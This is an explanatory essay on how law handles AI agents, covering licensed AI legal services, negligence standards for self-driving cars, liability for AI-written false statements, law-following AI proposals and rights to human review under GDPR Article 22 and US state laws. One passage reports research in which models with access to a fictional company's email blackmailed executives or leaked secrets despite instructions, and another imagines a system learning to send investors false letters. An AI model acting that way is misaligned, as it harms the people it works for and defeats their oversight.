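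Approval took eight months. The Law Gazette reports two of the conditions: the system may not propose case law, which AI is prone to inventing, and it needs the client's approval for every step. The client's approval catches factual errors better than legal ones, because a plumber, for example, can confirm that the job was finished and the bill unpaid but probably can't judge whether the claim form makes the legal case properly.

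Legally, the client depends on the firm's solicitors. Scottish Legal News' *England* notes that named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and that the firm must carry the minimum insurance required of any law firm. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Philip Young as head of legal practice. Because the rule attributes the system's output to solicitors, Young's licence is at risk if the letters are bad, whether or not he read them. Utah, by contrast, has promised not to discipline a doctor in a similar position.

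This may explain why the profession's response was milder. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025), Ian Jeffery, who heads the Law Society of England and Wales, called the authorisation a "significant milestone" but insisted on safeguards and on solicitors' continued accountability. The conditions the SRA announced did not include public error figures, so outsiders have less evidence for judging Garfield than for judging Doctronic.

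In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa eligibility and routes to citizenship. According to Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*, regulators elsewhere have not yet followed. LawFairy will be a harder test of the English approach because a mistake about a visa can do someone far more harm than losing a £600 claim.

### Advice from software that claims no licence

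Anyone can also ask a general chatbot to draft the same debt letter, with no solicitor or insurer behind it. In England, a person without a licence can largely do this work lawfully too, because only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, are reserved to authorised people. American states define the practice of law more broadly, and generally prohibit people without a licence from practising or pretending to be licensed. Software can avoid pretending to be licensed by including a disclaimer, but it is unclear whether it breaks the ban on unlicensed practice. If it doesn't, there is a loophole, because nobody owes the user a professional's duties of care and confidentiality when no professional is involved.

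In 1999, a federal court in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to unlicensed practice of law. Within months, the legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. That was a reasonable rule for a program that filled in standard forms. An AI agent can now question a user about their case, choose a strategy and draft the filings, and the same disclaimer might still exempt it.

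Recent enforcement has concentrated on false claims. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that describes itself accurately can comply with both and still give advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for support tasks.

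In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This leaves users responsible for involving a professional, though they often ask ChatGPT because they don't have one.

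These rules give companies an incentive to offer only advice and add a disclaimer. A company that does so may avoid both the eight months Garfield spent satisfying a regulator and the monthly reports Doctronic has to make to one. The different treatment has some logic, since a prescription or a court claim has legal effect and advice does not. But the distinction weakens once an agent can give the advice and then file the claim in the user's own name.

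A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it, even if users were told they were dealing with a machine. This would close the loophole, but it would also give companies a reason to withhold accurate answers from people who cannot afford a lawyer or find a doctor, unless New York created a licensed route for software, as Utah and England have.

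## Reasonable care, knowledge and intent

Most activities don't require a licence, and the law controls them through general rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care and the many offences of knowingly or recklessly causing harm. These rules rarely mention a human, but they depend on what a sensible person would have done, or on what somebody knew or wanted.

### Menlove's hayrick

In the 1830s a man named Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire. Badly stacked hay can catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned him that this rick might. He had insurance, and said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the rick, which may have made matters worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables, then destroyed two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

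In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove's lawyer argued that Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking great intelligence. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal said that liability based on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The jury had to decide whether Menlove had shown the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Courts now speak of a reasonable person, but the test is much the same.

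The test is harder to apply to software than it might seem because, although it ignores the limits of Menlove's intelligence, its content still comes from human nature. Jurors can say what a prudent person would have done because they know from experience how long people can concentrate, how far ahead they think and how quickly they react. They have no such experience of AI agents. The test also leaves some room for what the defendant knew, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. Menlove had heard the warnings, but it is less clear whether an agent knows of a warning it processed among ten thousand other documents.

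Jurors also rely on custom. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes research in which jurors cared much more about how common a precaution was than about its cost or effectiveness. For a new kind of agent, there may be no common precautions, or only the ones a few companies have chosen for themselves.

### Beating the human standard, and failing it strangely

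Regulators have sometimes had to quantify how a prudent driver reacts. A UN rule for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, includes a model of a competent and careful human who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 40 mph, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. An automated driving system (ADS) that started braking after half a second would travel only nine metres. If courts judged the ADS by the human's reaction time, its developer could let it react much more slowly without being negligent.

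Sensors raise the same difficulty. Even if no human could have seen Elaine Herzberg in time on the dark road in Tempe, the Uber car's lidar could detect her, because it worked in the dark far beyond a human driver's ability (Marchant, 2020). A standard based on human ability would excuse a company for failing to use that advantage.

Machines also make mistakes that people would not. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Few drivers would have moved the car without finding out where she was. This clearly falls short of the human standard, but that standard gives developers little guidance, because courts are used to judging human faults such as speeding or looking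 at a phone.

Britain has nevertheless chosen a human standard for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall. But a fleet could meet the standard across millions of miles and still occasionally do something that no careful human would.

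The Act's standard guides the decision to let a type of vehicle on the road. An earlier British statute, from 2018, governs compensation after a crash. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but doesn't have to show that it drove worse than a human would have.

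### A car accused of negligence

Oscar Nilsson, an American motorcyclist, tried to apply the human standard of care directly to a car. In December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt running Cruise's software was travelling at 12 mph through heavy traffic in San Francisco. It began to move left, then returned to its lane when a vehicle ahead slowed down. Nilsson had meanwhile ridden into the space it had begun to leave. They collided, and he fell and injured his shoulder. The police report blamed Nilsson for overtaking when it was unsafe.

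The complaint, in extracts published by Nilsson's lawyers at Lemberg Law, stated that the person in the Bolt's driver's seat had commanded the lane change, but blamed the car for the sudden return. It accused the Bolt of driving "in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane". Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, believes this was probably the first American court filing to accuse a robot of operating itself negligently. Because nobody can sue a car, the defendant was General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise.

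Nilsson claimed only negligence and did not allege a design or manufacturing defect, as the law firm Nilan Johnson Lewis (2018) observed. This was probably sensible, because he was asking for more than $75,000, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, and paying experts to examine the software could have cost more than that. Lawyers can argue about a lane change using the police report and the traffic code. Casey argues that courts can also infer fault from an automated car's detailed logs without identifying the faulty line of code. That should help claimants if they can get the logs from the company.

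GM settled within about five months, so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently or which standard would apply to it. The Star's *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018) reports that Cruise cars had been in 33 of the roughly 40 self-driving crashes reported to California since January 2017, and that officials had not found Cruise at fault in any of them. The cars may have been driving well among careless people, but a car that hesitates or brakes where a human would carry on can also lead to collisions that human conventions blame on the other driver.

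### Four standards for one crash

Suppose a courier company had bought the Bolt and was using it for deliveries with nobody inside. The car returns to its lane and hits a motorcyclist who has done nothing wrong. In one version, a careful human driver would not have seen the rider, but rival driving systems would have detected him. In the other, he is in plain view, but the software misclassifies his reflective jacket as a road sign, as rival systems also would.

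The rider loses in the first version under the reasonable human standard, because a careful human would have hit him too. In the second version, the driving was plainly negligent, and the court needs an attribution rule to decide whether it counts as the courier's or the manufacturer's.

A reasonable machine standard compares the car with other machines. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, reaches this standard in stages, starting from what he sees as an imbalance in the law. Victims of human drivers have to prove carelessness, while suppliers of machines are likely to be strictly liable, meaning liable without that proof. This discourages companies from replacing dangerous drivers with safer machines. If a supplier could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would let courts apply negligence law, judging what the machine did rather than how the supplier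 designed it. The supplier would still pay any damages.

Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would have courts ask whether a human driver had done as well as a computer, so a person could be liable despite doing their best. Eventually courts would compare machines with one another. The rider would then win against the manufacturer in the first version, because rival systems would have detected him, but lose in the second, because they all share the flaw.

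Under the reasonable deployer standard, the courier company pays if it skipped updates, ignored earlier near misses or sent the car somewhere it could not drive safely. If it used a well-reviewed car as the manufacturer intended, it pays nothing in either version. The Law Commission sees the same difficulty with a hospital that uses a diagnostic system properly. The hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care but may not have breached it, while the firm that prepared the system's training data may have had far more influence over the mistake yet owe them no duty of care.

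If the court treats the car as a product, the rider claims that its design was defective. He can use either of two tests in California. The first compares the design's risks with its benefits, and he can point to the rival systems to show that a safer design was possible. The second is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and consumers don't expect a car to drive into a motorcyclist in plain view.

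| Standard | Rider whom a human would have missed | Rider in plain view whom rival systems also misread |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human | Rider bears the loss | Courier or manufacturer pays, depending on the attribution rule |
| Reasonable machine | Manufacturer pays | Rider bears the loss |
| Reasonable deployer | Courier pays only if it was careless | Courier pays only if it was careless |
| Product | Manufacturer probably pays | Manufacturer probably pays |

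Product liability gives the rider the most dependable result, and it puts the cost on the company that can fix the software. Rustad adds that a manufacturer could not escape this liability through contract terms, which software companies commonly use to disclaim warranties and cap damages. Abbott would object that product liability makes a safe machine more expensive to operate than a dangerous driver. But Casey argues that "strict" liability for a bad design requires proof of fault in practice. If Casey is right, a manufacturer with a sound design has less to fear than Abbott suggests.

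Treating the agent as a product works less well when the agent does paperwork. Product liability generally covers injury and property damage, so it would not help someone whose agent only lost them money. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. A new European Union directive, which member states are due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it does not cover purely financial losses either. People with such losses may only be able to claim that the deployer was careless, unless a contract or a special statute helps them.

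Some scholars would combine the standards. Lawfare describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to call an AI unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same activity. The standard would become stricter as machines improved, and courts could ignore the software's inner workings. But if the combined rate were two injuries per million miles and the Bolt's were one, the Bolt would never be unreasonable, even when it drove into someone in broad daylight. An injury rate is a sensible basis for granting a permit, but it doesn't tell an injured person why this car hit them.

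An insurer will often pay, whichever party the court holds liable. Insurers might make careless companies safer by charging them more, but sceptics at the workshop pointed out that this does not seem to have worked in cybersecurity.

### Letters that nobody read

A court can judge a lane change by conduct alone, but most serious crimes and some civil wrongs also require a state of mind. In the Law Commission's example, an AI system learned to send investors false letters that no employee read, so liability could depend on whether anyone had the required state of mind.

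Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly, intending it to induce someone to enter into an agreement or being reckless about whether it will. If only a company's software wrote the statement, a prosecutor would first have to establish that the company "made" it. The Law Commission assumes that a court would accept this. The company's knowledge is harder to show, because no person knew anything that the law could attribute to the company. Rules that make a company liable for an offence by someone associated with it don't help the prosecutor either, because no person has committed an offence.

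That leaves recklessness, which requires that the company was aware of a risk that the letters would be false and unreasonably took that risk. The company knew the system was writing letters. But if it had tested the system thoroughly and found no false statements, it could argue that it did not foresee the risk or reasonably thought it remote.

An earlier case in Singapore shows why it matters whether a program learns. In 2017 a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the losing side argued that the program's owner must have known there was a mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at the programmer's state of mind. This made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input, so what it did reflected what the programmer had planned, whereas nobody planned the letters to investors.

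The gap is fairly narrow. Unless an agent also handles complaints, the company becomes aware of the risk once an investor complains, and continuing to send the letters then looks reckless. English courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as knowing it. Investors can claim damages themselves under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 if a false statement led them into a contract, unless the company proves that it reasonably believed the statement. A company in which nobody read the letters would struggle to prove this. The main difficulty is therefore punishing the company, and the company most likely to escape punishment is one that honestly trusted a well-tested system. That company may not deserve a conviction, but if it escapes one, other companies could conclude that they are safer not checking what their agents write.

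### Judging agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than ask what it actually intended. Where the law would require proof of a human's knowledge or recklessness, they would have courts ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. In their view, replacing a human agent with software should not reduce anyone's duty.

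Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers states of mind. American law protects someone who makes an honest mistake about a public figure, because people who feared liability for every error would say less. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no freedom of speech to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

Under this approach, a prosecutor in the investor case would only need to show that the company had been careless in testing or monitoring the system. Two US senators introduced a bill in December 2023 that would have gone further. For violations of securities law involving AI, it would have made companies liable without proof of a guilty state of mind, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. The bill did not become law.

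However, liability would fall on people and companies, who do respond to fear. A developer worried about defamation might stop its model from discussing politicians' criminal records, even accurately. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a human who knowingly defames someone just because listeners want to hear it. This reply is good for deliberate lies but weaker for honest mistakes, which the ordinary rule protects. The risk to developers may be modest in practice. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

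An objective standard raises a second difficulty in criminal law. A company whose software made false statements would be guilty if it had merely been careless, while a company whose salespeople made the same statements would be guilty only if the prosecutor proved knowledge or recklessness. Objective standards seem right for compensation, but for punishment, a separate, lesser offence of failing to take reasonable steps would be fairer than convicting a careless company of fraud.

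Others think courts could find something like intent in an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest examining its instructions, the information it had, its written reasoning, and the model's internal workings. They warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. In the investor case, a log showing that the system had noted that a claim was false and used it anyway would be strong evidence of deceit, but it would not show that any human knew the claim was false.

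### If a human had done it

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a simpler test, which asks whether the act would have broken the law if a human had done it. A salesperson who discovered that lies sell and kept telling them would clearly commit the offence, so under this test the system's letters are unlawful even though no employee knew about them. The California and New York laws on frontier models already include this comparison with a human. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would use it to make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties if their model's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind".

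O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this test the "Fictive Approach" and acknowledges that it is weak because agents may soon do things that no human can. An agent might deal with hundreds of people at once, delegate work to copies of itself or erase its own memory. If one copy of the investment system learned that a product had failed while another copy kept recommending it, a jury would struggle to imagine the human equivalent. The test also doesn't work for new laws that apply only to AI, because a human could not break them.

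O'Keefe prefers to impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. These duties are part of a larger proposal that he and his colleagues call law-following AI, which would require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when users order them to. They argue that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. The case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where officials often have legal immunity and a human subordinate's refusal is an important check on unlawful orders.

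The proposal would avoid many arguments about states of mind, since a system that never sends false statements breaks no rule against fraud. It is less certain that developers can build such a system. The Law Commission describes 2025 research in which some leading models, given access to a fictional company's email, blackmailed executives or leaked secrets even when told not to. Participants in the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI worried that agents might instead follow the law too strictly. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to overlook small breaches. Someone would also have to decide whether an agent follows a statute's literal words or its purpose.

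Placing a duty on an AI agent also leaves open who is responsible when the agent breaches it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always had human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law, while an AI agent may have none. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep developers and users responsible, but some participants at the workshop feared that discussing an agent's duties would draw attention away from those developers and users.

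### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the statute preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The ban prevents companies from arguing that nobody is liable because an AI agent acted on its own. But a company can easily rephrase this as an argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which often rests on the same facts. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments.

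The statute also does not create a duty or lower the standard of proof. The Law Commission imagines a rigorously tested household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, perhaps because it mistook the child for rubbish. If this happened in California, the robot's makers could not blame its autonomy. They would also struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because a robot that moves around a home might obviously hurt a child, even if nobody could predict exactly how. But if they had taken every reasonable precaution, they would not have been negligent, and the parents would have to show that the robot was defective. The statute would help even less with a fraud claim, because it only removes an excuse, and the claimant would still have to prove the knowledge that fraud requires.

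## Rights to human review under GDPR Article 22 and similar laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, was written with machines in mind, unlike the rules on negligence and fraud, which courts have to stretch to fit them. It restricts the decisions that machines make about people, and it often lets the person affected demand human review afterwards. But its drafters pictured a machine that decides roughly as a clerk does. The Article assumes one identifiable decision, made at one moment, that a person can reopen, and an AI agent may never make a decision like that.

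### Article 22 clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. Before that ruling, companies could argue that the paragraph was worded as a right, so they were free to automate until somebody objected.

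The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In both, the decision is easy to identify because it is the answer to an application.

The word "solely" has caused more trouble. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the British regulator's guidance on the Article as it stood before Britain replaced it, the word describes a process that is "totally automated". A process still counts as totally automated if a clerk only types in the applicant's details, but not if the clerk weighs up the result before applying it.

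A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as when a landlord's software ends a tenancy. The words "similarly significantly" extend the Article to decisions that greatly affect a person without changing their rights. For instance, nobody has a right to a mortgage, but a refusal can prevent a family from buying a house. Most targeted advertising doesn't affect people enough to qualify.

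Article 22(2), which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces, allows solely automated decisions in three situations: where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, and where the person has explicitly consented. Governments mostly rely on the second. Companies would like to rely on the first, but if "necessary" is read strictly, the exception would cover almost nothing, since a human can nearly always make a decision such as whether to grant a loan. Official guidance is more generous. Under it, automated sifting may count as necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job.

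A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises the decision only has to contain "suitable measures", which need not include human intervention. A stricter rule covers sensitive data such as health records.

In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing connects the Article with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The Article's exceptions fit the weaker view of respect better than the strong view his account suggests, since a hearing afterwards would hardly be enough to justify decisions that were degrading in themselves.

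### A human added for show

Article 22's prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to escape it by adding a person. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee clicks "confirm" two seconds later. If the click counts as human involvement, the refusal falls outside Article 22 and the applicant loses the right to human review.

In February 2018, three months before the GDPR applied, the national data protection authorities finished guidelines warning that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as a reviewer.

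Guidelines do not bind courts, and the people affected lost the first important case. British and Portuguese drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the cases. In March 2021 the district court accepted this, so Article 22 did not apply to the deactivations.

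In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers did or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts closed. Uber therefore had to explain how it had reached the decisions. Six months later, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 because it still had not properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers.

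The court of appeal based its decision largely on the lack of evidence that the company's reviewers had any real influence on decisions. It expected the company to provide that evidence, which is sensible because only the company knows what its reviewers did. But the drivers needed a trade union, a campaign group and more than two years of litigation to get that far. A driver who receives a message saying that "our team has reviewed your account" cannot tell whether anyone did.

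On the same day, the court ruled on other claims against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. It found that the companies made automated decisions with significant effects when they matched drivers with passengers, set prices and scored drivers for the likelihood of fraud. The court took account of the matching system's effect on a driver's income, although it could have dismissed each match as trivial because a single ride is worth a few pounds to a driver.

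Penalties may be growing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine against Uber, which would be far more than anything the Amsterdam courts ordered. A fine of that size would cost a company more than it saved by using token reviewers.

### A score that counts as the decision

A company can also split the work of making a decision with another company. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had not made the decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

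If that argument had succeeded, the woman could not have used the rules on automated decisions to get her score explained. The bank made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and those rules would not have required SCHUFA to tell her.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a consumer's credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly, to include several acts that affect a person in different ways. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

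The ruling closes the gap between the credit agency and the bank, and makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a human at the bank make the decision. But it leaves open how much reliance on the score counts as drawing on it "strongly". A lender who refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores is plainly covered. Coverage is much less certain if loan officers overrule the score in four cases out of ten, and the credit agency may not know how often they do.

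A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

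This standard is practical for a credit score, which is a number calculated from a few dozen facts. It requires information that people can use, rather than an equation that would tell an applicant little. It works less well when software has chosen which facts to consider.

### Forty choices before a refusal

Suppose a self-employed translator asks a bank for an €8,000 loan, and an AI agent handles the application from start to finish. In eleven minutes the agent makes forty small choices. It chooses which of her accounts to examine, and looks at the last twelve months rather than twenty-four. She received €30,000 in those months. At the seventeenth step the agent finds a €3,000 payment from her sister's publishing company and misclassifies it as a family loan; it was her fee for translating a book. That leaves €27,000 in income, or €2,250 a month. The bank requires at least €2,400 a month,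 so at the fortieth step the agent refuses the loan.

Human intervention limited to the refusal would not help the translator, even if the loan officer had full authority to change the result. The refusal is the most obvious of the forty steps to treat as the decision, because it has a date and a letter and is the only one the translator hears about. But it only compares two numbers, so a loan officer who reopens that step alone will see that €2,250 is less than €2,400 and confirm the refusal.

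A lawyer might argue instead that the seventeenth step was the decision, because everything afterwards drew strongly on it. With the fee included, her income would have been €2,500 a month and she would have qualified. But suppose she had earned more the year before, and averaged €2,600 a month over twenty-four months even without the fee. Then using twenty-four months instead of twelve would also have got her the loan, so the refusal can't be traced to a single step.

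The bank could also point to its managers' decisions, months earlier, to set the €2,400 threshold and approve the agent. But those decisions concerned nobody in particular, and no manager considered whether the payment from her sister's company was a fee. If setting the policy counted as human involvement, no decision would ever be solely automated.

The best reading is probably that all forty steps together are the decision. This fits the Court of Justice's broad use of the word and protects the translator wherever the mistake occurred. It also means that a human reviewer must be able to see the steps, find the one the translator disputes, correct it and run the rest again. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of applications would contain at least one mistake. Most of these mistakes would not affect the outcome, but the reviewer cannot know that in advance.

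Under this reading, an experienced loan officer might take longer to read through forty steps than to assess the application afresh, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. A bank could reasonably reply that the law should require a fresh assessment instead. That would be fine for a loan, as long as the officer started from the bank statements and not from the agent's summary of them.

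Explanations can have the same problem. The bank might tell the translator that she would have qualified with another €150 a month. This is true, and it looks like the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case. But it would lead her to try to earn more when she had already earned enough. To contest the refusal, she needs to know that the agent classed a €3,000 payment as a loan.

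An agent also makes it harder to decide who counts as involved. If an employee checks the translator's passport at the ninth step, she has taken part in the process but has had no influence on the refusal, so under the regulators' guidelines the decision should still be solely automated. If she checked the seventeenth step instead, with the bank statement in front of her, she would be involved in the step that mattered, even if she never saw the refusal. Where a human intervenes can matter more than whether one does, and the word "solely" does not deal with this well.

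An agent that manages a credit card might lower a customer's limit by €20 every week. After thirty weeks the limit is €600 lower, but no single reduction significantly affected the customer, and there was no obvious moment to object. The Amsterdam court's approach to ride matching suggests that judges could look at the combined effect, but Article 22 doesn't specify how they should do so or from what date.

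A human reviewer also cannot always undo or reconstruct an agent's decision. Before the translator complains, the bank's agent may have reported the refusal to a broker's agent, which then offers her worse terms elsewhere. The bank can reverse its own refusal, but not those offers. It may also have updated its model by then, so rerunning the application would test a different system from the one that refused her. A right to human review of an agent's work therefore depends on a duty to keep records, including the data, model version and instructions the agent used.

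### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

More recent laws have either moved away from the word "solely" or defined it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

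This puts the regulators' old warning about token reviewers into the statute. But the Act is more permissive than the EU's Article 22 in that a British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate an ordinary loan decision. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The general prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

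Ministers can also create deeming provisions by making regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. These might rule out a two-second click, but a government under pressure to help lenders could instead deem a brief check meaningful and restore the loophole that the definition seemed to close. It would be better to specify what the reviewer must be able to see and change.

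### Trigger words in California and Colorado

California regulators finalized rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide, but the regulators removed this after businesses objected to how much ordinary software it would cover.

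The Californian rules stop applying to a decision only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is the clearest definition of human involvement in any of these laws. The bank employee who clicks after two seconds would not meet it. It is harder to say whether a diligent officer would meet it by reading everything in the file if the agent chose what went into the file.

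If the rules do apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result. It can therefore have a human either make the decision for people who opt out or review it for people who appeal.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law that replaced the state's broader AI Act of 2024. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that makes or "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, so a company can fall under it even if a human makes the final decision.

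The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Colorado law, unlike the Californian rules, has no general exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. Colorado's new law requires that the output actually affect the outcome, whereas the old one covered output that was merely capable of altering a decision. ZwillGen suggests that a company might still fall outside the law if a reviewer looks at every output and the information behind it and then exercises independent judgment. The company would have to show that the reviewer actually did this.

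In the translator's case, Colorado's wording would work better than Article 22's. Classing a payment as a loan is an inference, and it materially influenced the refusal, regardless of who made the final decision. It is less clear whether the wording covers the choice of twelve months. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes tools that "summarize, organize, or present information for human review" without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. An agent that influences a loan officer only by leaving information out of a summary might fit that exclusion.

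Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that consumers can see and correct their data and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration of an adverse result, but cannot opt out of the technology. Only the state's attorney general enforces the Act, and consumers cannot sue under it. The right to correct data would help the translator if it covers the agent's label on her payment as well as the amount and date.

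### New York City and the employers who published nothing

Under New York City's hiring law, companies decide for themselves whether the trigger words apply. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. Candidates have no right to human review under the law. They can ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

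The city's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion, but the agency that enforces it defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by humans. An employer who scores candidates by software can stay outside the law by giving an interview slightly more weight.

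*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have concluded that their tools fell outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

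Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination law for whether one group's success rate is too far below another's. The tools may have been fair, but it seems more likely that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish, since a bad audit would give rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

Enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's agency had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates who never get a notice are unlikely to complain, because they have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

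The five laws divide according to what a human reviewer changes.

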